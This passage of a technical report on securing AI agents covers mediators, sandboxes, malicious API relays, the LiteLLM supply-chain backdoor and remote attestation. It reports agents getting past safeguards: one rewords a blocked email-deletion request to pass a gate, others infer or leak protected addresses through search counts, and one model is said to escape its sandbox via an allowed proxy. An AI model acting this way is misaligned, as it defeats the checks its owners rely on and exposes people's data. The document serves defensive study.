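Handles did best, but they suit only tasks in which the agent doesn't need to read the data. The disk agent could use a handle to move a log to the archive, but not to find out why the log grew, which requires reading it. All three methods also depend on someone having labelled the secret correctly.

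AGATE's check for copied text fails if the agent changes the text. In one test, the gate refused a request to permanently delete emails because the request contained text from an untrusted file. The agent reworded the request, and the gate let it through. The mailbox was simulated, but an agent could get past the gate the same way with a real one.

### Protected values that the agent works out

In four of the 1,065 trials with OBPE, the agent's answer contained an exact protected email address that the agent had never received. The agents worked out the addresses from people's names and the company's usual email format, sometimes while explaining why they wouldn't disclose them.

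Another agent revealed parts of hidden email addresses by counting search matches. OBPE hid the email field from replies but let the agent search it, so the agent searched for parts of addresses and reported two matches for "@partner", one for "yara" and one for "singh". The automatic scoring recorded no failure because no complete address appeared.

This method can reveal a whole value quickly. Suppose an agent can search by the first letters of a hidden ten-letter name. It tries each letter of the alphabet in the first position, keeps the one that matches and moves on to the next position. That takes at most 26 × 10 = 260 searches, although there are more than 100 trillion possible names. At 200 calls a minute, the agent would finish in under two minutes, and each search on its own would look harmless.

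Filtering a reply is therefore weaker than noninterference, the guarantee that protected data has no effect on anything the agent receives. If D is the database, v a protected value in it and q the agent's requests, the two guarantees are:

```
filtering:        v does not appear in reply(D, q)

noninterference:  reply(D, q) = reply(D′, q)
                  for all q, whenever D and D′ differ
                  only in protected values
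```

Filtering concerns a single set of replies, while noninterference requires the replies to be the same for any two databases that differ only in their hidden data. The search for "yara" satisfies filtering, since the reply is only a number, but it violates noninterference because the number would be zero if the hidden address belonged to someone else. To prove noninterference, the owner would have to account for everything that might depend on the hidden data, including counts, error messages, the order of results and response times.

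Noninterference wouldn't prevent the guessed addresses, though Millstone and colleagues treat them as part of the same gap. The agent guesses from the visible name, so it would make the same guess if the company changed the hidden address. The remedy is to hide the name as well or to stop treating a predictable address as a secret.

Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding counts, withholding results for very small groups and limiting the number of searches, although they tested none of these. Banning all searches on hidden fields would be simpler, but it could also disable the owner's rules that use those fields to determine which records an agent may receive.

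### How far to trust the results

In most of these tests, the people who built the mediator also wrote its policy and chose the attacks. A policy written with an attack in mind will tend to stop that attack. For example, in Liu's main test, both mediators blocked all 18 attacks and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. Liu then removed HCP's checks one at a time. Seven of the 16 removals, including the removal of the approval check, let no additional attack through. Separate tests showed that six of those seven checks do stop something. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence about checks that the 18 attacks don't exercise.

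Chen and colleagues' OpenAgentFlow checks each action against fixed rules and the session's history, then passes unclear cases to language models. On the team's own 300 test cases, it blocked 95.35% of attacks and wrongly blocked 7.81% of legitimate actions. On 1,220 recorded actions from an outside benchmark, it caught 96.59% of unsafe actions and interfered with 1.96% of safe ones.

OpenAgentFlow also did well on the outside benchmark, but in a different way. On the 300 home-made cases, the fixed rules got 280 right, two fewer than the full system. On the outside benchmark, 41% of actions went to a language model for a final decision. When that model judged every action on its own, it caught seven more unsafe actions than OpenAgentFlow but interfered with 99 safe ones, compared with OpenAgentFlow's 17. AgentSpec, an older rule-based system published at another peer-reviewed conference,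 came within one point of OpenAgentFlow's accuracy on the home-made cases but fell 17 points behind on the outside ones. Chen and colleagues adapted AgentSpec for the comparison, so its own developers might have got better results from it.

Recorded actions can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal, and simulated services leave out much of what goes wrong in real ones. Some queries in OBPE's simulated services were faulty, but excluding the affected trials changed the estimated drop in failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 points. Liu's tests used real MCP servers instead of simulated ones, but no model chose the calls.

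Finding no successful attacks in a small sample also doesn't establish that the true success rate is near zero. Kodathala ran 20 unprotected banking trials with each model, and no attack succeeded. If a model's true attack success rate were 14%, 20 trials would still produce no successes about one time in 20.

Attacks by outsiders would be better evidence. Kodathala cites a public contest in which 879 attempts failed to get past another gateway, the Open Agent Passport, under a restrictive policy. But a strict policy can stop every attack by allowing very little, so the result should be reported alongside a measure of completed work.

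A failure rate of zero also covers only the calls that pass through the mediator. These rates apply to a real system only if its owner first closes the routes around the mediator, such as an agent's built-in tools.

### Delay and the work of writing rules

Fixed rules add very little delay:

| Mediator | Measured delay |
|---|---|
| Kodathala's gateway | At most 0.03 ms per decision |
| Chen and colleagues' fixed rules | 99% of decisions within 0.1 ms at the first stage and 0.5 ms at the second |
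| Liu's gateway | 0.03 to 0.10 ms per file copied |
| Liu's HCP | 0.26 to 0.31 ms per file copied |
| Bühler and colleagues' containers | 0.3 to 0.6 ms per operation on average, plus 90 to 430 ms when a server starts |

Users wouldn't notice these delays, because GPT-6.1 Sol took a median of 4.6 seconds to answer each request in Liu's tests. A decision that needs a remote service takes longer, and Kodathala reports a median of 53 milliseconds for the Open Agent Passport. Checks by a language model are the slowest, with a single call taking 1.1 to 12.5 seconds in Kodathala's tests.

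Memory use can matter more than time. HCP keeps every task and log entry in memory, and its memory use grew by 7.7 megabytes over 1,000 file copies, compared with 0.7 megabytes for the gateway. An agent that made 200 calls a minute, enough for 100 copies, would add about a gigabyte a day unless the owner moved old records out of memory.

The larger burden is the time people spend writing rules. Two of the AgentBound researchers each spent eight hours writing manifests by hand for 24 MCP servers, or about 20 minutes per server. These manifests only list kinds of access, such as reading files or using the network. Rules about particular folders, amounts or recipients would take longer.

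Language models can write first drafts of manifests cheaply. Bühler and colleagues generated two for each of 296 servers, one in each of two permission vocabularies, for $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest. They compared 48 of them with handwritten versions, and 28 were identical. The other 20 contained 29 errors. In 23 cases, the draft left out a permission that the handwritten version included, which would probably stop part of the server from working. In the other six, it granted an extra permission.

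The researchers also sent 96 generated manifests to the servers' developers. Accuracy was 80.9% among those who replied, but 74% didn't reply, so a company can't count on developers to check the drafts. One developer wanted access limited to the specific environment settings the server uses.

Rules also need corrections after they go into use. The owner of a list of known payees has to update it before each payment to someone new. Zhang and colleagues found that their gate was refusing commands because the agent's description of a command repeated text the agent had just read. They changed the gate to check only the parts of a call that send or write data, which removed all four false refusals in a repeat test. Owners need to read the refusals regularly to find such errors, and should plan time for this from the start.

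## What has to be trusted in the runner itself?

The low failure rates in these tests depend on the mediator working as its builders intended. On the full server, Rex needs the operating system's permission to delete old logs for the agent. If that permission covers the whole log folder, Rex could also delete last night's log. Only Rex's own policy check prevents this, so a fault in Rex could cause damage that the agent couldn't cause by itself.

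### The parts behind one check

GitHub sorts the trusted parts of Agentic Workflows into three layers. The substrate includes the hardware, the kernel, the container software and the three trusted containers that handle the agent's traffic. It mainly isolates components from one another. The configuration determines which components exist, how they connect and which tokens each one receives. The plan divides a job into stages and limits what passes from one stage to the next. For example, Safe Outputs holds back the agent's writes.

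GitHub expects the substrate's protections to hold even if an attacker can run any code in the agent's container. If the substrate fails, the configuration and the plan may not protect anything. Even a sound substrate doesn't correct a bad configuration. If someone gives a container the wrong token, the substrate will keep that container separate from the others, but the container will still have the token.

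A company can use the same layers to list what it depends on. Suppose the disk agent runs in a container beside a sidecar that holds its GitHub token, and sends Rhai scripts to Rex on the server through AWS Systems Manager.

| Layer | Part | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | Processor, memory and firmware | A hardware flaw lets one program read another's keys |
| Substrate | Kernel | A program with control of the kernel deletes the log without going through Rex |
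| Substrate | Container software | The agent can read the sidecar's token |
| Substrate | Code of Rex and the sidecar | A bug skips the policy check for one operation |
| Substrate | Interpreters and translators | The sidecar mistakes a push for a download |
| Configuration | Network rules and accounts | The agent's container has a second way out |
| Configuration | Policy | A rule permits deleting logs that the investigation needs |
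| Configuration | Keys and tokens | The GitHub token covers every repository |
| Plan | Delivery of the script | A shell treats part of the agent's text as a command |
| Plan | Order of the steps | A job runs before anyone has approved it |

The step that delivers the agent's script also has to be trusted, though it is easy to overlook. In the sample from Trusted Remote Execution, a shell handles the script before Rex starts, so Cedar can't restrict this step. Systems Manager normally runs such commands with administrator's rights, so a mistake here could do more damage than any script that Rex would later accept. The owner should keep the step as simple as possible and test it with badly formed scripts.

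The inventory also has to cover anything that can change these parts. AI Engineer's chapter on sandboxes lists the management plane, the system that administers the sandboxes, among the things an owner still has to assume are sound. In this deployment, anyone who can edit the Systems Manager document or install a new version of Rex can change what the agent can do. GitHub uses a compiler to check each workflow's configuration before the workflow runs. In strict mode, the compiler rejects workflows that give the agent write permission or use a wildcard to allow whole families of domains. This catches many mistakes, but it means the compiler has to be trusted too.

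Some mediators need broad privileges to do their job. GitHub's MCP gateway starts other containers through Docker's control socket, and a program that can use that socket can usually take control of the whole machine. A bug in the gateway could therefore put the machine at risk, even though the gateway's own task is modest.

The parts of the runner that a company writes itself probably deserve the closest review. The news site Forkast reports that standard isolation software held up across Anthropic's deployments, and that the flaws appeared in custom code connecting agents to their surroundings. Standard components have many users and have been attacked and repaired for years, while a company's own connector may have had one reviewer.

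Connectors are especially risky when they share a process with the mediator. HCP, the runtime that Liu tested, connects to each service through small programs called adapters. A malicious adapter could call HCP's internal functions or change its stored data, so Liu counts adapters as fully trusted. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* similarly warns that the shell is a mediation layer and "not a hardened sandbox", because it runs in the same process as the customer's own code.

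The services that the policy allows the agent to contact must also be trusted. In July 2026, a model under evaluation left its sandbox through a package proxy that the sandbox permitted, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026). GitLab advises owners to limit what such a proxy can connect to, and to protect any service an untrusted agent can reach as if it were exposed to the internet.

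### What can a compromised runner do?

An attacker who controls a runner can use every key it holds. If one sidecar holds tokens for GitHub, the cloud account and the email service, the attacker gets all three.

The attacker can also approve their own actions. Rex's policy engine runs inside the runner, so changed code can skip it. A separate approval service doesn't solve this by itself, because a runner with the right key can ignore its answer. The target service also has to verify the approval before it acts. Liu notes that the code protecting an approval in HCP shows that nobody has altered the message, but doesn't prove that a person reviewed the request.

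False results may be harder to notice, because the agent sees the server only through the runner. Suppose a compromised runner falsely reports that the evidence archive already has a copy of the billing log. The agent passes this on, and the engineer approves the deletion. The log is then permanently lost, even though the agent and the engineer both acted sensibly on the information they had.

The runner can write false records too. It could leave out a deletion or log one that the agent never requested. Where rules depend on history, a false record also changes later decisions. If the runner logs a successful test that never ran, the sample Strands rule will allow the next "git push". InfoQ concludes in its article on Dogwood that such policies "mean nothing" without a log the owner can trust. Liu describes HCP's log as useful for evaluation but neither durable nor tamper-evident, so it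 doesn't meet that standard. An owner can reduce the problem by sending each record straight to another machine, where the runner can add entries but not edit them. Comparing the runner's log with the target service's log may reveal entries the runner left out.

A compromised runner is still limited by its permissions in other systems. GitHub treats each token as a limit on what a component can do to outside systems. If the sidecar's token covers only the billing repository, an attacker who takes over the sidecar doesn't gain access to the payroll repository.

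### Who secures a self-hosted sandbox?

When a customer runs the tools for Claude Managed Agents on its own machines, Anthropic and the customer split these responsibilities. In its security model, Anthropic commits to protecting the sessions and the work queue, keeping customers separate from each other, and limiting what the agent receives in its context. The customer is responsible for almost everything on its own side.

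The first thing that has to be trusted is the sandbox image, the package of software from which each sandbox starts. Anthropic doesn't inspect the image and couldn't detect a malicious program that came in with one of its components. Anthropic recommends running the worker without administrator rights, removing system privileges it doesn't need, and making the main file system read-only.

The customer also has to limit outgoing network traffic, because otherwise a tool that an attacker controls can contact any machine on the internet. flyingpenguin's *US Big Tech Agent Code Sandboxes Are Broken*, a critical commentary, reports that AWS ships its version of this sandbox with internet access switched on because the worker needs a connection to Anthropic.

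The environment key is perhaps the most sensitive item. It lets a worker collect sessions from the customer's queue and send back the results of tool calls. A thief with this key could start their own worker, claim the disk agent's session, receive its commands and answer them with invented output, all without accessing the customer's server.

Anthropic can detect unusual patterns of use, but it can't know that a key has leaked. The customer has to notice and revoke it. Anthropic checks the key on every request, so the thief's next call after revocation fails. The damage is also limited to one environment's queue. Anthropic therefore suggests a separate workspace and environment for each group of users or programs that shouldn't trust each other. According to flyingpenguin, the AWS version goes further by keeping the more powerful key, which can create sessions, off the virtual machine and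 giving the machine only the lesser key at the last moment.

Anthropic offers a second secret that covers a single session. The worker needs this secret to reach the agent's memory stores, which reject the environment key. The customer has to pass it only to the sandbox serving that session and keep it out of logs and shared folders.

Anthropic doesn't separate one tool from another inside the sandbox. If the disk agent runs an untrusted log parser and a database client in the same sandbox, the customer has to keep the parser from reading the database password. The customer also decides how long to keep the conversations and tool output that pass through the worker, because Anthropic can't delete copies on the customer's machines.

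Customers who self-host still have to trust Anthropic, because the model and the harness run on Anthropic's side. They rely on it to request the tool calls that the model actually made and to apply the permission settings correctly.

### When the provider runs the sandbox

If the provider runs the sandbox, the customer has less to do but must trust the provider more. Cloudflare's *Sandbox* describes a separate virtual machine that can't read the agent's storage or settings and can reach the internet only if the customer allows it. The customer also has to trust Cloudflare with any keys Cloudflare adds to the agent's requests, a feature described in its *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA*.

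| Matter | Customer runs the sandbox | Provider runs the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Software image | The customer builds and hardens it | The provider supplies the base, and the customer answers for any additions |
| Network limits | The customer's firewall enforces them | The provider enforces the customer's settings |
| Keys for outside services | The customer stores them | The provider has access to any key it adds to requests |
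| Separation of sessions | The customer arranges it | The provider arranges it, including separation from other customers |
| Files and tool output | They stay on the customer's machines, apart from what the agent receives | They are on the provider's machines |
| Signs of an intrusion | The customer monitors its own machines | The customer depends largely on the provider's monitoring |

A customer can test some of these promises, such as the network limits, from inside the sandbox, but can't easily test whether another customer's program or one of the provider's employees could read its files.

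For those parts, the customer mostly relies on documentation. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, complains that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's overview of its own sandboxes as an exception. A customer can at least use good documentation to work out which promises to test and which failures to ask about.

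Monitoring is a problem in both arrangements. Forkast reports complaints from companies whose security software can't monitor activity inside an agent's sandbox, because the isolation that contains the agent also keeps the software out. The mediator's log may then be the only detailed record, so a false entry is more serious.

A small company is probably safer with a well-documented provider, since building and maintaining strong isolation takes skill that few small companies have. Self-hosting makes more sense for a company whose files can't leave its own machines, provided it has people to look after the image, network and keys.

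### Relays that changed the agent's commands

Researchers have found mediating services that abused their position. Many agents reach their model through a relay, usually called an API router, which gives one account access to models from several providers. Like a sidecar, the relay decrypts the traffic, so it can read everything the agent sends and change the model's tool calls before the harness receives them.

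Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code. The researchers also sent cloud keys through the relays as bait. For 17 relays, someone then used the keys, and another theft emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

Two of the malicious relays were hard to catch. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a detailed account of the study, reports that one behaved normally for its first 50 requests and the other attacked only agents running without human approval on projects written in Rust or Go. Both would have passed a short trial, so a company can't establish that a mediator is honest just by testing it briefly.

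Most of the relays came from a market in cheap, resold access, and the study left out services for large companies, so its rate of about 2% isn't an estimate for mediators in general. The study does show that some operators with this kind of access will use it.

A user may not know which relays handle the traffic, because one reseller can buy access from another and the user configures only the first. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon began to arrive. It included 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval.

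Fu, Li and colleagues followed the attack through to the agent's actions in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). They placed a relay that tampered with replies between the model and four agents, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, and tested 400 malicious changes of increasing subtlety. The crudest changes replaced the model's reply, while subtler ones also rewrote the explanation so that the malicious command appeared to follow from it. Without added defences, none of the four agents stopped any level of attack. A list of permitted actions and a review by a language model each helped, but neither prevented every attack.

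The harness has no original reply to compare with the altered one. Better judgement by the model wouldn't help, because the change happens after the model has answered. A separate runner still gives some protection. If a relay changes "measure the log folder" to "delete the log", Rex refuses because the policy doesn't permit the deletion, whoever wrote the command.

That protection depends on the quality of the policy. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocked downloads from unlisted domains and installations of unlisted packages. Crosley reports that it stopped every ordinary attack in a synthetic test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time. The filter also did not protect secrets that the relay had already read in the agent's requests.

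### The LiteLLM releases of March 2026

A software update can compromise a previously safe mediator. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies host themselves to reach many model providers through one interface, so it often holds the keys for all of them. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two backdoored versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to an address that didn't belong to the project. In version 1.82.7, the code was in the gateway program. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, so the code could steal secrets even if nobody used the gateway.

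FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) is a first-hand account from the company that reported the attack to PyPI. An MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor had brought in this version as an indirect dependency, without the company's engineers deliberately installing it. A bug in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, which led an engineer to investigate. Without the bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

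FutureSearch also found that the code looked for a Kubernetes account on the infected machine. If it found one, it tried to read all the cluster's secrets and install itself on every machine in the cluster. The harm depended on the account's permissions. This is a particular concern for runners that create and delete environments in Kubernetes, because they need broad permissions.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the LiteLLM founders' written account of a public meeting, traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when it built its software. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system didn't pin it to a fixed version. The build system ran every step in one shared environment and kept long-lived publishing keys there. The compromised scanner could therefore read those keys, which it didn't need for scanning code.

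Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies. Copies installed from the source code were also safe, because the attackers had uploaded their packages directly to PyPI without changing the source code.

Crosley describes an August 2026 LiteLLM advisory about a separate flaw that put the gateway's keys at risk without any malicious release. Any user with an account on a company's gateway could make it send its provider keys to an address the user chose, because the gateway checked requests against an incomplete list of forbidden settings. LiteLLM has fixed the flaw. A gateway that allowed only known settings and tied every key to a fixed destination would have avoided it.

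### Does a mediator only move the trust?

These failures support a serious objection to the whole approach. A company that doesn't trust its agent adds a mediator, which it then has to trust instead and which holds every key in one place. The security firm NetSPI warns in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* that a compromise of a gateway like LiteLLM "exposes your entire LLM provider surface area".

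Suppose a company has ten agents that each hold one key, and each agent has a 5% chance of losing its key in a year. The company loses half a key a year on average, and the chance of losing all ten is negligible if the agents fail independently. If one gateway holds all ten keys instead and has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the average loss falls to a tenth of a key, but the chance of losing all ten at once rises to 1%.

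Ten separate sidecars with one key each would keep the lower average and make a total loss much less likely. That again assumes they fail independently, which they wouldn't if they all installed the same backdoored release. So the objection that a mediator can concentrate risk is correct. Whether using one is worthwhile depends on how much harder it is to compromise than the agent, and on how much a single failure exposes.

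The mediator is a small program with fixed rules, which makes it much easier to examine than the agent. An agent has to interpret text from strangers as part of its work, and nobody can list in advance everything that text might lead it to do. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, show how small the trusted part of a relay can be. Their design, AEGIS, puts only the 851 lines of code that handle messages inside a trusted execution environment, which protects that code even from the machine's owner. Logging in users, choosing accounts and counting usage stay outside, in programs that never receive the messages.

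In tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack from the study of malicious relays and added about six milliseconds to each request. Its owner can still refuse service and see the size and timing of messages. The design relies on the processor and on a program on the user's side that checks which code is running before it sends anything.

AEGIS, though, only carries messages and has no rules about what an agent may do. Adding such rules means trusting more code, as Marc Brooker admitted about Strands Box. If a sidecar parses Git's format, for example, a parser bug could let a push to main through. In the statement that Help Net Security quotes, Brooker adds that every design in this field has trade-offs.

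Trusting the runner is easier to accept when its duties are separated. The complex parser can run in one process without any keys, while a much smaller program holds the GitHub token and sends it only to GitHub. A bug in the parser might then approve a bad request, but the attacker wouldn't get the token. Liu's experiments suggest that dividing the checks need not weaken them. The gateway that matched HCP in the main test checked the caller and the approval, but left resource permissions to a separate service. The tests didn't include an attacker who had taken over the gateway, so they don't show how much the division would help in that case.

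Keys with a narrow scope limit what one failure exposes. According to Strands Agents' *Configuring Strands Shell*, the shell adds a key only to requests under a particular web address. It doesn't add the key again if the server redirects the request, even to another address on the same host, so a redirect can't send the key to a server that records it. Short-lived keys also help, unless the company stores them beside a long-lived key that can issue new ones.

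Short-lived runners are destroyed after a job, which removes anything an attacker left behind. They do little against a backdoor in the image, because every new runner starts with the same backdoor. The backdoor can send out a runner's keys as soon as the runner starts, so a short lifetime doesn't protect them.

A company therefore has to control which software its runners start with. After the attack, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build system and began signing its container images. Dholakia and Jaff also plan to wait before adopting new versions of other people's packages. A one-day delay would have protected LiteLLM's own users, since PyPI removed both bad versions on the day they appeared.

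A signature shows only that someone with the signing key approved the file. If LiteLLM had kept a signing key in the same environment as its publishing keys, the attackers could have signed their versions too. Checking the package against the public source code would have been more useful here, because FutureSearch found no matching release on GitHub.

Somebody still has to read that source code, which is much more practical when there is little of it. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in AEGIS's code and asked two ordinary coding agents to look for them; one found eight and the other found all ten. The trial was small and the researchers chose the faults, but it suggests that a company without its own security team could at least get a useful first review from such agents.

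The best protection against a compromised mediator is a check that the mediator can't change. On the full server, the operating system can deny Rex's account write access to the evidence folder, so a fault in Rex can't destroy the evidence there. GitHub's protection of the main branch still holds after an attacker takes over the sidecar, provided the sidecar's token can't turn that protection off.

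## What can attestation and signed records prove about a runner?

Suppose the company's evidence archive accepts uploads only with a secret key, and a separate key service controls which programs get it. Rex, on the full server, requests the key over the network. The key service can't inspect the server, so it can't verify whether the request comes from the Rex that the company reviewed or from a copy with the policy check removed. A password wouldn't prove which one sent the request, because an attacker who took over the server could read the password and send it.

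Remote attestation gives the key service hardware-signed evidence of which software the server loaded. To find out what that software did afterwards, the company needs records that can survive an attacker who controls the runner.

### Remote attestation step by step

Attestation relies on the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE), which in this example shields the whole virtual machine in which Rex runs, even from the server's owner. Products differ in the details, but the exchange usually works like this:

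1. **Expected value.** The company builds the virtual machine's software from reviewed source code, computes a hash of the result and gives the hash to the key service.
2. **Measurement.** When the server starts the virtual machine, the TEE computes a hash of the software it actually loads.
3. **Challenge.** The key service sends a fresh nonce.
4. **Signature.** The runner passes the nonce to the TEE, along with a hash of the certificate for its encrypted connection. The TEE signs a statement that contains both values and the measurement.
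5. **Comparison.** The key service checks the signature against certificates from the hardware maker or cloud provider. It then compares the measurement, the nonce and the certificate's hash with the values it expects. It also checks that debugging is off, since a debugging mode can remove the protection.
6. **Release.** If everything matches, the key service sends the archive's key over that connection. Otherwise it sends nothing.

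With invented values, the signed statement might look like this:

```
measurement:   4be1...   (hash of the loaded software)
nonce:         83d0...   (from the key service)
certificate:   c27f...   (hash of this connection's certificate)
debugging:     off
signature:     by the hardware's attestation key
```

Without the nonce, an attacker could save a statement from the genuine Rex and present it after installing an altered version. Without the certificate's hash, the altered version could forward the challenge to a genuine runner elsewhere and return that runner's answer as its own.

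Wu and colleagues tie attestation evidence to a specific connection. In their design, two guards set up an ordinary encrypted connection, then compute a value from the connection's secrets, a nonce, the intended recipient and the permissions the sender wants. The receiving guard's TEE signs evidence containing a hash of this value, so the evidence can't be reused on another connection. The guards pass no data from the agent until the evidence has been verified.

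RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, gives these roles standard names. The runner is the Attester, and its signed statement is the Evidence. The Verifier checks the Evidence against a policy and issues Attestation Results. The Relying Party, here the key service, uses those results to decide whether to trust the runner. In the steps above, the key service is also the Verifier. A large company might run one Verifier for many services so that each service doesn't have to keep its own list of approved software, but a mistake in the shared list would affect them all.

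### Airlock: one virtual machine for the agent, another for its supervisor

*Airlock*, a November 2026 design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, uses this hardware to protect an agent's mediator. Abdollahi and colleagues started from OpenShell, whose supervisor checks the agent's traffic. Normally, software on the host computer keeps the agent and the supervisor apart, so whoever controls the host controls both. Airlock shuts out the host by running each in its own protected virtual machine (VM). If they shared one VM, an agent that took over the VM's operating system could reach the supervisor.

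The agent's VM has no usable network card or disk. It has one virtual device for connections and another for files, and the supervisor's VM, called the Airlock VM, operates both. When the agent opens a connection, a helper program passes the request to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request, adds any credential the policy allows, and opens the real connection through its own network card.

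The Airlock VM also manages the disk that supplies the agent's VM with files, including its system files. A policy engine in the Airlock VM checks each file request against a list of permitted paths before the Airlock VM carries it out. These rules apply to every program in the agent's VM, including OpenShell's helper. The agent can keep a temporary copy of a file in its own memory, but it can't get a file from the disk without passing the check.

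The processor's firmware lets the agent's VM share memory only with the Airlock VM, and neither the agent nor the host can change this arrangement while the VMs are running. The Airlock VM's attestation covers the arrangement as well as the software, so a remote verifier can confirm which supervisor is running, which agent VM it is paired with, and that the host can't read the memory they share. In the paper's example, a booking website uses this to check that a reservation comes from an agent confined under a known policy.

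Airlock also sends records of the agent's file accesses and connections to Azure Confidential Ledger, an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new HTTPS connection waits until the ledger has stored its record, because nobody can undo a connection once it has left the machine. File accesses go ahead immediately, and Airlock sends their records about every two seconds. If nothing happens, Airlock still sends an entry every ten seconds, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a broken log.

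The guarantees depend on how far an attacker gets:

| | Attacker controls the agent's VM | Attacker controls both VMs |
|---|---|---|
| File and network rules | The Airlock VM still enforces them | They no longer protect anything |
| Credentials | The attacker can't read them, but can have the supervisor use them in requests the policy allows | The attacker can read them |
| Records already in the outside ledger | Unchanged | Unchanged |
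| Records from the last few seconds | They reach the ledger | Those of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests may be lost |
| Later records | Reliable | Worthless |

If the agent somehow reaches the network without going through the Airlock VM, it still doesn't have the user's credentials.

These guarantees come from an analysis of the design, while the experiments measured speed. The analysis doesn't cover physical attacks or harmful use of a service that the policy allows. A hostile agent could still signal to a hostile host, for example through the timing of its actions. The Airlock VM has its own Linux kernel, so its trusted code is much larger than Anderson's reference monitor concept allows.

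### What Airlock costs

When Abdollahi and colleagues built their prototype, no commercial processor had the features it needed from Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. They therefore measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, an inexpensive development board, with software standing in for the missing hardware. The results are estimates, and they compare the prototype with OpenShell running entirely inside one protected VM.

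| Measure | One VM | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Average task, from request to answer | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
| The same, with the outside ledger | Not applicable | 95.0 s |
| Part of the task spent on local work | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message between agent and supervisor | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |

The task times come from 12 tasks that the agent OpenClaw ran six times each with GPT-6.1 Sol. With Airlock, local work took a third longer, but the user waited only 7% longer because most of the wait was for calls to the model. Small differences are uncertain because the model didn't take the same steps each time. For example, disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock, but in fewer steps.

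Most of the ledger's cost came from waiting for it to store each new connection. A task opened 14.6 HTTPS connections on average, and each waited 259 milliseconds:

14.6 × 0.259 s ≈ 3.8 s

Large transfers between the agent and the supervisor slowed more, with throughput falling by 51% to 70%. File operations were at most 14% slower, except when a program had to save every small write to disk before continuing. Those writes took 2.5 times as long. This would hardly affect an agent that reads logs, but it would probably slow one that runs a busy database.

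### Proof that a guardrail ran

Attestation can also cover a single answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who talks to someone else's agent, such as a Telegram bot. The developer claims to check every answer with a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's messages. The user cannot verify this, and the developer wants to keep the agent's instructions private.

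In their system, the TEE loads and measures a public program that contains the guardrail. That program then loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. When the agent gives answer r to message x, the TEE signs the measurement m together with a hash of the conversation:

proof = Sign(m, Hash(x, r))

The user works out the expected m from the public source code and computes the hash from their own copy of the message and answer. If everything matches, the answer came from the program with that guardrail. In tests, the check caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the proof and all 100 changes to the answer.

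The guardrail and the agent ran 25% to 38% slower inside the TEE, and each proof took another tenth of a second. The TEE also needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as a small ordinary machine that could run the agent.

A valid proof can still accompany a harmful answer. In Jin and colleagues' own test, the guardrail model Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe messages. Since the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test harmful answers against it in private until one gets through. The agent could bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the TEE, so the researchers suggest letting developers supply only prompts, not code.

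Llama Guard also ran at an outside service, which the program contacted over the internet, so the proof covers the program but not the model. The user has to trust that the service ran the right model and returned its verdict unchanged.

### A sealed relay for model traffic

AEGIS, a sealed relay by Xie and colleagues, handles messages inside a TEE. The user's software checks the TEE before sending anything. Some other protected relays let users check only after the relay has received the message, which is too late if the relay is untrustworthy.

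The user also needs a reason to trust the expected measurement. The relay's operator publishes the source code with exact build instructions, so anyone who builds it gets the same hash. The operator must also enter each version in a public log that can only grow. If the operator gave one user a special version, the log would contain a trace of it.

The TEE's software contains a fixed list of model providers and their addresses, and the operator can send the message only to a provider on that list. A successful check therefore shows that reviewed code carries the message to a listed provider and returns the reply unchanged, but not that the provider is honest or that the model's tool call is safe.

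AEGIS adds roughly six milliseconds to a small request. The same code without the protection added 3.7, so the protection accounts for about two. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte message and 183 for a four-megabyte message. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds.

AEGIS's operator can still see the size and timing of each encrypted piece of a streamed answer. Xie and colleagues cite research in which an observer reconstructed text from this information. The TEE could pad each piece to hide its size, but the prototype doesn't do this.

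### What a matching measurement leaves open

Xie and colleagues describe attestation as proof of "code identity, not benignity". It can only enforce a decision someone has already made about which code is good. If the company had built its approved image with the backdoored LiteLLM 1.82.8, the measurement would have matched and the key service would have given the backdoored image the key.

The measurement may also leave out the policy. In the Rex samples, the policy arrives with each job, after the TEE has measured the software, so the key service could be connected to a genuine copy of Rex running under a policy that permits everything. The company should either include the policy in the measured image or have the runner add the policy's hash to the signed statement.

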